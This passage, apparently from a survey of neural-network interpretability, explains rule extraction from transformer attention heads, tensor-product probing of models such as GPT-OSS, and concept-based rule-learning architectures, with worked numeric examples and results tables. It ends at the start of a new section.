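Here xᵢ is the activation vector at position i, which is t or an earlier position. W is a weight matrix that determines what information the head copies, and aₜᵢ is the share of attention that position t gives to position i. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one position leaves less for the others.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned this computation into rules. They used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors going into and coming out of a head into features. Substituting the input features into the head's equations gives two kinds of score. An *attention score* measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier token. A *value score* measures how much that earlier feature then raises or lowers a given output feature. Combinations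 of the two scores yield three types of rule:

- A *skip-gram rule* activates the output feature when one token follows another, with any text in between. For instance, one feature in the model's first layer is active when "then" comes somewhere after "If".
- An *absence rule* suppresses the output feature when a particular earlier token is present. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it.
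- A *counting rule* depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

An absence rule works because attention is limited. Suppose "com" gives 80% of its attention to "://", which has a value score of 1, and the other tokens have value scores of 0. The output is 0.8. If "twitter" also appears, it might take 50% of the attention and leave 40% for "://". If "twitter" has a value score of −0.5, the output falls to 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

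This example also shows why people miss such rules when they name a feature from the texts that activate it most. They would see many web addresses and call it a web-address feature, without noticing that Twitter addresses were missing. Feature absorption leaves similar gaps in a concept.

Because there are far too many pairs of features to list, Friedman and colleagues kept only some of them. For each output feature, they selected the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts. They then described each output feature as a list of its top pairs joined by "or".

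The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 randomly chosen features from each attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers tended to need more rules than those in early layers, and the rules still fit them less well.

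This test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations. Friedman and colleagues also measured precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, and counted it as perfect whenever a set of rules predicted no activations. High precision therefore means little for a short list of rules unless recall, the share of real activations that the rules predict, is also high.

Skip-gram rules alone leave out much of the suppression. By Friedman and colleagues' lowest figure, more than a quarter of the features have an absence rule. To check that such rules have a real effect, they added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the beginning of texts that activated first-layer features. On average, the activations fell further with each added copy.

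Even accurate rules of this kind explain only a small part of the model, because each describes when a feature in one head is active, while the model's output depends on the combined effect of many heads and layers. The input features in a rule also need explaining. In the first layer, each corresponds to particular tokens, but in later layers they are features that need rules of their own. GPT-2 small also has 144 attention heads, so 100 rules for each of 100 sampled features per head would make 1.44 million rules.

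### Symbolic structure in a network's vectors

A skip-gram rule depends on the order of two tokens, but many tasks depend on the arrangement of a whole sentence. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* whether networks solve this problem with an implicit symbolic structure.

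Their hypothesis uses *tensor product representations*, which Smolensky proposed in 1990. A structure consists of *fillers*, such as words, in *roles*, such as subject and object. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r and so gives a table of numbers for that pair. Adding the tables for all pairs, and then applying a linear transformation, gives the vector for the whole structure:

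E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Suppose the fillers are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles are "first" = (1, 0) and "second" = (0, 1). If W and b change nothing, "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3), so the representation includes the order of the letters. In a real network, W can stretch and rotate these vectors so that nobody would notice the pattern by looking at the numbers.

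DISCOVER, the method that McCoy and colleagues use, tests for this structure in four steps:

1. Choose a network and collect its vectors for many inputs.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, a hypothesis about which roles the fillers occupy.
3. Train f, r, W and b so that the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.
4. On new inputs, put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and check whether the final output is still correct.

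McCoy and colleagues first studied a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies of the network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on new lists, and then tried five role schemes. In the list Q M Z C, for example, M's role could be "second from the left", "third from the right", both at once, "the letter between Q and Z", or "present", which ignores order.

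With roles that combined both positions, the formula could replace the encoder and the decoder still gave the correct output for at least 99.98% of lists in every copy. Positions from the right did nearly as well, but positions from the left did badly. This makes sense because the decoder has to output the last letter first, and that letter's position from the left varies with the length of the list. The scheme without order also failed, but it worked well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, since the original order no longer mattered.

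The scheme based on two-sided positions averaged at least 97.3% accuracy across four network designs and three tasks. It allowed only 21 different roles but gave better results than roles based on neighbouring letters, which allowed 729, so the successes don't come simply from giving the formula more freedom to fit.

The results on language models are more complicated. McCoy and colleagues studied seven models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They used the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, assuming that it summarises the preceding words. They trained a separate decoder to recover those words, then gave it vectors from the formula. It recovered every simple sentence with a subject, verb and object. For more complex sentences, plain word positions worked much better than grammatical roles. These tests show what information the vectors contain and how it is arranged.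 Because the decoder was a new network, they don't show whether the language models use that information.

McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three kinds of sentence transformation. They replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer and had the model answer from the replacements. The best role scheme identified each token by its place in the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and assumed that each vector also held information about earlier tokens. With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

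DISCOVER extracts a formula for how the network encodes its input, not a rule for its decision. In the reversal network, the original decoder still does the reversing. In the arithmetic task, each term of the formula depends on one number or symbol and its role, and GPT-OSS still has to combine the terms into an answer. This result makes it more plausible that a language model applies something like symbolic rules, because it has structured information to apply them to, but the rules themselves have yet to be found.

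### From matching a network to explaining it

In the train experiments, a rule could easily match a network's outputs without describing how the network works. Each classifier was about 99% accurate, so the true definition of a type, applied to the true concepts, would agree with it on about 99% of drawings whatever the classifier did internally. A fidelity of 99% is therefore poor evidence that a rule describes the mechanism. The few drawings that the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because a rule that describes the mechanism should get them wrong too.

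The mapping networks could also raise fidelity artificially. They take their input from the classifier's later layers, which contain information about its answer as well as about the drawing. A mapping network for "passenger train" might partly detect that the classifier will answer "type B". A rule built on that network's output would then match the classifier because the output already reflected the classifier's answer.

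Leite and colleagues report stronger evidence for the method. They modified the data so that two different rules defined the same category, "On". One rule required the bottom left or bottom right to be on, and the other required the top left or top right to be on. They then trained 50 networks. The induction program always found the same rule when it used the true concept labels, but when it used concepts read from the activations, the results fell into three groups, containing 22%, 42% and 36% of the networks. The extracted rules therefore reflected differences between networks that the data alone could not reveal. However, those differences might be in which concepts were easiest to read rather than in which ones the networks used.

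Whether an extracted rule must correctly describe a network's internal workings depends on the rule's purpose. Horváth, Balcerak Jackson and Bauckhage treat an account of a black-box model as a scientific theory in the sense of van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Such a theory must fit the observed data and suit its users' needs, but it need not be true of things nobody observes. By this standard, a short rule with high fidelity is a good theory of a classifier, which is reasonable if people only want to predict the classifier's outputs on familiar inputs. Someone who wants to change the classifier, or to trust it in new conditions, needs a rule that also describes its internal workings correctly.

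#### Fidelity and simplicity

People want short rules, but shortening a rule usually leaves out exceptions. This was hardly a problem for the train classifiers, because their categories already had short definitions. In GPT-2 small, adding rules improved the description of a feature, and features in later layers needed the most rules. A person could read the single rule about "If" and "then" at a glance, but a list of 100 alternatives is hard to check or remember.

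Simplicity can also be misleading, because when several rules fit equally well, an induction program that prefers short formulas will return the shortest, even if the network uses a different one. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of DISCOVER. If a network encodes only positions from the left, roles that combine positions from the left and right will still approximate it perfectly, because the approximation can ignore the position from the right. A successful formula therefore includes everything the network's decoder needs, but may also include distinctions that the network never makes.

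#### New conditions

Fidelity is an average over a particular set of inputs, so it can change when the inputs do. Suppose a driving network responds only to the brake lights of the car ahead, and researchers extract the rule "stop if red light". Their test set has 100 images. Of these, 50 show a red light, and 49 of those also show a braking car. The other 50 show neither. The rule and the network agree on 99 images. In 100 images of empty streets at night, perhaps only 5 of the 50 red lights have a braking car in front of them. The network would then stop in 5 images and the rule in 50, so they would agree on only 55, even though the rule is as accurate as before about when a car should stop.

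The word insertions by Friedman and colleagues show a milder version of this in a real model. Only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a suppressing word, so a description that left out these words would score almost as well on ordinary text. The omission mattered much more once the researchers inserted such words. Similarly, if the type C train classifier relies on trains being long, a rule without that condition could fit the original drawings but fail on a collection of short trains. Stan and colleagues list drift between an extracted description and its network as a typical problem in using these methods in practice.

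#### Untrained networks as a control

Extraction can yield a good model even from a network that has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. The process moves between the states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. X sorted the transformers' activations into four groups, matched the groups to the states, and counted how often each group followed another. The counts gave transition rules to compare with the true ones.

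When the symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, the extraction error was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones with the same design, where 0 is a perfect match. Randomly shuffling the group labels raised the trained transformers' error to 0.379, but this doesn't show that training produced the pattern, because the visible symbols already revealed most of it and even random weights preserved it. With less informative symbols, trained transformers had a lower error than untrained ones (0.221 against 0.271). With very uninformative symbols, the extraction failed altogether.

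This control is easy to run and would also suit mapping networks. If a mapping network can read "freight train" equally well from an untrained classifier, its accuracy is not evidence of what the trained one has learned. Mapping networks could not read "open-roofed car" from any of the train classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers had at least discarded some information, but this is a less direct check.

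#### Causal substitution

Interventions can test both rules and single concepts, and they give stronger evidence than fidelity does. For the type B classifier, researchers could take a long freight train and change the activations to represent a long train without freight, leaving everything else unchanged. If the extracted rule describes the mechanism, the classifier should stop answering "type B". The two train studies tested whether concepts were readable and whether rules matched, but they did not report such an intervention.

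McCoy and colleagues ran such interventions. Because their formula is a sum, they could replace one filler-role pair in a vector with another. For example, to turn the representation of Q M Z into that of Q M U, they subtracted the term for "Z in third place" and added the term for "U in third place". The formula specifies the exact change, so a wrong formula should usually produce the wrong output.

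Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS produced the predicted output in 90.3% of cases on average. For example, when the model is given −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 in its activations should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed only the structure. When McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject, the model responded in 98% of cases as if it had been given the rearranged sentence. Moving a prepositional phrase, which requires changing many pairs at once, worked in 89.2% of cases.

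In these experiments, editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to change which word was present, but changing its role generally required editing the vectors of other words too. A probe on a single token could therefore find a concept but miss much of the model's information about that concept's role in the sentence.

Extracted transition rules alone cannot show whether a trained transformer uses the extracted states. X tested this by intervening on the network, patching in activations from other sequences and measuring how far the prediction moved. In the easy condition, a replacement from a different state changed the prediction much more than one from the same state, with a gap of 0.227. The gap was 0.072 in the middle condition and only 0.002 in the hardest. So the transformers did use something like the extracted states in the easy condition.

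Successful interventions support a rule only for the kinds of inputs and changes that researchers have tested. The GPT-OSS tasks used short inputs built from templates, and people had to supply the role schemes. The analysis also took more than 3,000 GPU hours for one fairly small model. Checking a rule about whether a message makes a threat would be harder, because nobody can list the relevant roles in advance or generate every way of phrasing a threat. Stan and colleagues list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as one of the field's open problems.

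## Models that learn rules over a layer of named concepts

Researchers who extract a rule from a finished network still have to show that the network uses the concepts in the rule. Another approach is to design the network so that its output depends on named concepts. Ordinary neural networks, which were more accurate, displaced early versions of this design from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with modern networks and found that it lost little accuracy. Later systems replaced the design's final step with one that people can read as a logical rule.

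### Two stages and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, q, turns an input x into k concept scores, and the second, u, computes the output u(q(x)) from those scores alone. To turn an ordinary network into such a model, engineers resize one of its layers to k neurons and train each neuron to match one named concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels c₁, …, cₖ as well as the usual output label y.

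Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- *Independent* training fits the stages separately. The second stage learns from the correct concept labels, although in use it will receive the first stage's predictions.
- *Sequential* training fits the first stage, then fits the second to the first stage's predictions.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L(u(q(x)), y) + λ∑ⱼLⱼ(qⱼ(x), cⱼ), added up over the training examples. The first term measures the error in the output, and the others measure the errors in the concepts.

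The number λ sets how much the concept errors count. As it approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concept labels, and as it grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings, but its second stage never learns to handle the first stage's mistakes. Sequential training fixes this problem. Joint training also lets the concepts change in whatever way improves the output, which allows leakage. For example, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a joint model with only one concept predicted the output far better than the concept's true value allowed.

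Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the models predicted a radiologist's grade of arthritis severity from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For the birds, they predicted which of 200 species was shown from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
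|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with probes) |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, measured as a root mean square on the grading scale. On the birds, it increased the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Using probes to find concepts in the ordinary network after training produced about three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck did (last column).

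The bird results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had the label "black wings", every crow got it. Each species then has one fixed list of concepts, and the second stage mainly matches lists to species. A concept can also count as correct when it is false of the bird in the photograph, for example when a young bird does not yet have its adult colours.

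Even a perfect bottleneck makes only the inputs to the decision readable. In both the X-ray and bird models, the second stage was not a rule that someone could read and check. For the X-rays, it was a small neural network with three layers. For the birds, it was a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, one for each combination of 112 concepts and 200 species.

### Why concept embeddings helped accuracy and hurt readability

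A bottleneck also loses accuracy when its concepts leave out information needed to predict the class. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case from photographs of celebrities, with six concepts and 256 possible classes. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so a model that uses only those values cannot tell all 256 classes apart.

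Their solution was to represent each concept by a vector, called an *embedding*, as well as a probability. From each image, the network computes one vector c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent. It estimates the probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

For example, if p = 0.8, c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, −1), the embedding is (1.6, 0.6). The second stage receives the embeddings of all the concepts. A person can still correct a concept by setting p to 0 or 1.

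The extra accuracy comes from computing c⁺ and c⁻ afresh for each image. Two photographs can have the same probability for "smiling" but different embeddings, so the embeddings can pass on details that no concept covers. For the same reason, people can no longer interpret the final step. Nobody knows what the 1.6 in the example stands for, so a rule such as "if the first number is above 1.5" doesn't explain the prediction.

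Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, measured the gain on a different task with celebrity photographs. Concept embeddings reached 65.4% accuracy, as good as a network without concepts, while bottlenecks with plain scores reached about 50%. Researchers later designed rule-learning systems to reach this accuracy with a final step that people can read.

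### Formulas from a truth table

A *Logic Explained Network* is a neural network that takes named concepts as input and produces a logical formula for each of its outputs. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a general framework. Such a network can be the second stage of a bottleneck model. In the paper's example, a classifier for animal photographs yields "wolf ↔ snow ∧ tree", which lets the reader see that the training photographs were biased.

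Their formulas are in first-order logic and begin with "for every x", but x stands for a whole input and each concept is a property of that input. The formulas can therefore express no more than propositional rules.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, give one version of the method in detail. For each output, it works as follows:

1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it into the network. Call the sum γⱼ.
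2. Turn these sums into shares, αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / ∑ᵢexp(γᵢ/τ), where τ is a constant. The shares add up to 1, so the concepts compete.
3. Divide every share by the largest one, and multiply each concept's score by the result before passing it on.
4. During training, add a penalty for the entropy of the shares, −∑αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is lowest when a single concept has the whole share, so the penalty favours using few concepts.
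5. After training, discard concepts whose scaled share is below 0.5. Round the remaining scores and the output to 0 or 1, and list the combinations that occur in the data in a truth table.

Suppose that a driving network has the sums 3 for "red light", 2.8 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "rain", with τ = 1. The scaled shares are 1, 0.82 and 0.14, so the formula leaves out "rain". The truth table has three rows in which the car stops, and each row becomes a conjunction. Joining them with "or" gives

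stop ↔ (red light ∧ ¬pedestrian) ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian) ∨ (red light ∧ pedestrian)

This is a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, an "or" of "and"s. A standard algorithm shortens it to "red light ∨ pedestrian".

The example also shows two ways the formula can go wrong. The network still receives "rain" at 14% of its strength, so rain can change a close decision even though the formula omits it. And the table contains only observed combinations. If no image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the third conjunction would be missing and, according to the formula, the car would drive on when both are present.

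Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: predicting which intensive-care patients would recover, identifying electoral democracies among 202 countries between 1789 and 2020, sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and recognising the 200 bird species.

| Task | Entropy network | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Fidelity of formulas | Consistency of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
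| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 29% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46% |
| Odd or even | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 36% |

The entropy networks were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks. They were clearly more accurate than decision trees on two tasks, although Barbiero and colleagues had limited the trees' height to keep their rules short. Only the entropy networks recovered the correct definitions on the digit task, such as that a number is odd if it is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

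The formulas are less reliable than these accuracies suggest. On the intensive care data, the formula disagreed with the network in about one case in five. The last column shows how often the same concepts turned up in the formulas when Barbiero and colleagues trained on five different portions of the data. For intensive care this consistency was 29%, so a doctor could get quite different reasons from two equally accurate networks.

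### A new rule for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the *Deep Concept Reasoner*, which computes each output by evaluating a rule, so the rule always matches the network's decision. The model uses concept embeddings to write the rule and plain truth degrees to evaluate it. For each output, a small network maps each concept's embedding to a *polarity* φ, which is near 1 if the rule requires the concept and near 0 if it requires the concept's absence. A second network gives each concept a *relevance* ψ, and the rule ignores concepts whose relevance is near 0.

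With truth degree cᵢ for concept i, the model computes

ℓᵢ = min(max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ))

ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ measures how well the concept meets the rule's requirement, and ŷ is the truth degree of the output. The formulas use Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the model with the rule "banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow", which ignores whether the fruit is soft. The following calculation applies it to a soft, fairly yellow fruit:

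| Concept | c | φ | ψ | ℓ | max(1 − ψ, ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Round | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For "yellow", for instance, ℓ is 0.8, the smaller of max(0.05, 0.8) = 0.8 and max(0.2, 0.95) = 0.95. "Soft" fits its polarity badly, but its low relevance raises its final value to 0.9, so it does not affect the result. The truth degree of "banana" is the smallest value in the last column, 0.8, and a reader can see that "yellow" limits it.

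Barbiero and colleagues tested whether the model could learn rules that people already know. In one task, the model was given two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum, without labels for the digits or a definition of addition. It got 97.4% of the sums right. Four neuro-symbolic systems that had been given the rules of addition scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The model's rules for the larger sums matched the true ones. For example, its rule for 17 was a 9 followed by an 8 or an 8 followed by a 9. On a simpler logical task, the rules revealed a mislabeled example. The researchers also applied the model to molecules that can cause mutations. No list of concepts existed for these molecules, and the researchers could only check that many rules contained chemical groups with known harmful effects.

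These rules are readable one decision at a time, which is called *local* readability. The polarity and relevance networks can produce a different rule for each input, and people can't read how the networks choose it. Given a green banana, they might mark "yellow" as irrelevant and use the rule "banana ↔ ¬round". This rule explains the decision about that banana, but a reader can't use it to predict what the model will do with a cucumber.

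Barbiero and colleagues describe the model's overall behaviour by joining the rules it generated for the training examples with "or". The joined formula is an approximation, and they acknowledge that it may not match the model's exact reasoning. For example, if it includes the green banana's rule, it would classify every cucumber as a banana, although the model might generate a stricter rule for cucumbers and not classify them as bananas. Researchers have since applied the polarity and relevance networks to language models, as in *CLMN* (2025).

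### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

*Global* readability means that people can read how the model maps concepts to outputs for every possible input, before anyone uses it. The *Concept-based Memory Reasoner* of Debot and colleagues comes close to this by learning a fixed *rulebook*. Each rule in the book is a conjunction that gives every concept one of three roles: positive, negative or irrelevant. For each input, a neural *selector* assigns a probability to every rule, and the model then evaluates the rules on the concept scores:

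p(y = 1 | x) = ∑ₛ p(s | x) ∏ᵢ mₛᵢ

Here p(s | x) is the probability of selecting rule s. The factor mₛᵢ is the probability of concept i if its role in the rule is positive, 1 minus that probability if its role is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

Suppose a rulebook has two rules, "stop ← red light" and "stop ← pedestrian", and the probability of a red light is 0.9 and that of a pedestrian is 0.2, as in the earlier driving example. If the selector gives the first rule a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the probability of stopping is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If it swaps those two probabilities, the probability of stopping falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The car then drives through the red light because of the selector's poor weighting, even though the rules and concepts are correct.

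#### How much the selector decides

Debot and colleagues prove that with at least three rules their model can compute anything that an ordinary neural classifier can. The proof uses one rule that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector outputs "yes" by picking the first rule and "no" by picking whichever of the other two fails on the current input, so in this construction the concepts have no influence on the answer.

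This explains how the model can stay accurate when important concepts are missing, but it is also a loophole. In response, Debot and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards *prototypical* rules, meaning rules that resemble the concepts of the examples for which the model selects them. A rule for "apple" should then list what apples usually look like. The term applies only to positive examples, so when the model answers "no", the selected rule may have little to do with the input.

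They compared the model with others on several tasks, averaging results over three runs. The digit task is again to add two digits, but this time the concept-based models also learned from labels for the individual digits. The face task is to identify wavy hair, black hair and sex, and the review task is to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | Faces | Birds | Reviews |
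|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with linear layer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Bottleneck with small network | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Memory Reasoner | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

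The figures are percentages of inputs with every output correct, except for birds. The bird figures measure how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 50 being chance. The first row contains zeros because a linear layer cannot recognise a sum such as 17. It would need to give high scores to 9 and 8 and to 8 and 9, but low scores to 9 and 9 and to 8 and 8. This is impossible because the first two scores together use the same weights as the last two, so both pairs of scores have the same total.

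The Memory Reasoner was the most accurate of these rule-based models on every task, and it came close to or beat the network without concepts. The Deep Concept Reasoner did much worse than its earlier results had suggested, especially on faces and birds. In the second column, where the models had no concepts for 0 and 1, accuracy fell by 25 points for the bottleneck with a small network and by less than three for the Memory Reasoner. The Memory Reasoner also stayed accurate on faces however many concepts Debot and colleagues removed. The missing information can only have come through the selector, so the fewer concepts such a model has, the more its decisions depend on the selector, which people can't read.

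#### Finding and editing rules

The model recovered all the correct rules in every run on digit sums. It did the same in a task that involved telling odd coloured digits from even ones, where it correctly treated colour as irrelevant. The other datasets have no known rules for comparison, but the learned rules made sense. For example, one rule labels a review as negative if none of the food, ambience and noise level is good.

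Because the rulebook is explicit, people can edit it during training. Debot and colleagues gave the model a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules of addition, so it learned wrong ones. Partway through training they added correct rules by hand, such as one that gives 8 for a 3 followed by a 5. The model learned to select the new rules where they applied, and in every run its own faulty rules changed into correct ones. An engineer can also forbid certain roles for a concept, for instance by making a person's sex irrelevant in every rule. But the selector still takes the whole image as input, so it could still choose rules based on sex.

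#### Checking rules before use

A computer can also check the rulebook for properties that must hold whichever rule the selector picks. The check treats the selection of each rule as an unknown, requires exactly one to be selected, and tests whether the property always follows. Debot and colleagues verified that the addition model never relies on more than one digit per image. They also verified that a face model never predicts wavy hair when its "bald" concept is on, because every rule that can yield "wavy hair" requires "bald" to be off.

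With the two driving rules above, one can prove that the car never stops without a red light or a pedestrian, but not that it always stops for a red light, because the selector may pick the rule about pedestrians. To guarantee that, the designers would have to learn rules for "go" instead. If every such rule requires "red light" and "pedestrian" to be off, the car can't go while either is on. This proof applies to actual red lights and pedestrians only to the extent that the two concepts are grounded correctly.

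A successor, presented in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), also applies learned rules to the concepts themselves. The network predicts only a few concepts directly, and the model uses the rules to derive the others from them. People can then read how the model arrived at a concept such as "bird of prey", as well as what it concluded from that concept.

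### Learning only the missing parts of a rule

The systems above learn all their rules from data, while many neuro-symbolic predictors get all their rules from people. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, cover the range in between with a *choice operator*, written as square brackets. For example,

stop ↔ [red light, brake lights] ∨ pedestrian

leaves one part of the rule open, and training has to decide between "red light" and "brake lights". Without brackets, the rule is fixed. With brackets everywhere, the model has to learn the whole formula.

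To make the choice trainable, the model gives each alternative i a number zᵢ. It subtracts the average of the two largest numbers from all of them and applies a sigmoid to turn the results into weights between 0 and 1. If three alternatives have the numbers 2, 1 and −1, subtracting 1.5 leaves 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the weights are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08. Exactly one weight is above 0.5, and its alternative is the current choice. Random noise during training keeps the model from settling on a choice too early. The model then combines each weight with its alternative using a fuzzy "and" and joins the results with "or".

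Like the Deep Concept Reasoner, this model uses Gödel logic, in this case so that people can extract the rule without loss. Suppose the chosen alternative has a weight of 0.6 and a truth degree of 0.7, while the other has a weight of 0.4 and a truth degree of 0. Rounding these values before combining them, as the extracted rule does, gives "true". If "and" meant multiplication, the model would compute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to "false" and so disagrees with the extracted rule. Gödel logic takes the minimum, 0.6, which rounds to "true". Bizzaro and Daniele rely on a theorem that this agreement holds for every formula and every input, apart from values of exactly 0.5. The formulas of the entropy networks had no such guarantee.

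On 12 standard tabular datasets, Logic of Hypotheses had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85. An ordinary neural network scored 0.89, and a leading rule learner based on multiplication scored 0.87 before its rules were extracted and 0.84 afterwards. Logic of Hypotheses performed poorly on the two datasets with the most classes. On letter recognition, for instance, it scored 0.77, while the neural network scored 0.93. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) similarly builds "and", "or" and "not" into the structure of the network.

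A harder test used noughts and crosses, with pictures of handwritten digits in place of the marks. The model had to learn to recognise the marks and find the rule for winning, and its only feedback was whether X had won. The version that learns formulas in disjunctive normal form did better than all the others in the comparison, and in 4 of 30 runs it found exactly the right formula, with all eight winning lines. Another model, built from logic gates, scored 0.96 as a continuous network but only 0.37 after Bizzaro and Daniele converted it to discrete logic. They named the marks after training by checking which digits each unit responded to.

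### First-order rules from images

All of these rules are propositional. A system that learns first-order rules from images must also find the objects' categories, which earlier systems usually got from labels. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) introduced γILP, which needs no labels for individual images. It groups similar images into clusters, treats each cluster as a category, and learns the clusters and rules together. To learn the rules, it substitutes different images for the variables in possible rules and trains a network whose weights show which conditions belong in each rule.

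In one experiment, the input was a sequence of handwritten digits, 0, 5, 1, 5, 2, 5 and so on. The system had to describe the images in odd positions, and it learned

target(X) ← succ(X, Y) ∧ before₂(X, Y) ∧ target(Y)

An image X belongs to the group if some image Y in the group comes two places later and shows the next higher digit. A rule like this works for sequences of any length, whereas a propositional rule would have to list every position.

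γILP also learned complete rules for four relations between pictured numbers, such as "less than" and "even". It failed on multiples of three and of five. The rule for three is that a number is a multiple if it comes three steps after another multiple, and this takes four variables. The rule for five takes six, and γILP could not find rules of that length within the time limit. GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2025, learned complete rules for all six relations from the same kind of images, even though Gao and colleagues had replaced the names of the relations with random strings.

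γILP did better than GPT-5 on images of coloured shapes for which nobody had defined any relations. With 30 training images for each task, it reached 100% accuracy in recognising images that contain something red, and also those that contain a triangle. GPT-5 reached 38% and 78%. These figures are the best of ten runs, so typical results are probably lower. In a harder task, the images had to contain two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. Here γILP reached 75%, and its final rule mentioned only the pair with different colours, so it accepted some images that lacked the other pair.

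The relations in these rules began as unnamed placeholders. To name them, Gao and colleagues gave language models the images in the clusters that each placeholder connected, which produced names such as "same shape with different colors". Three language models produced matching names, which shows that the clusters were easy to describe. The names still need testing on other images, as the names of neurons do.

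## Information that passes through concepts unnoticed

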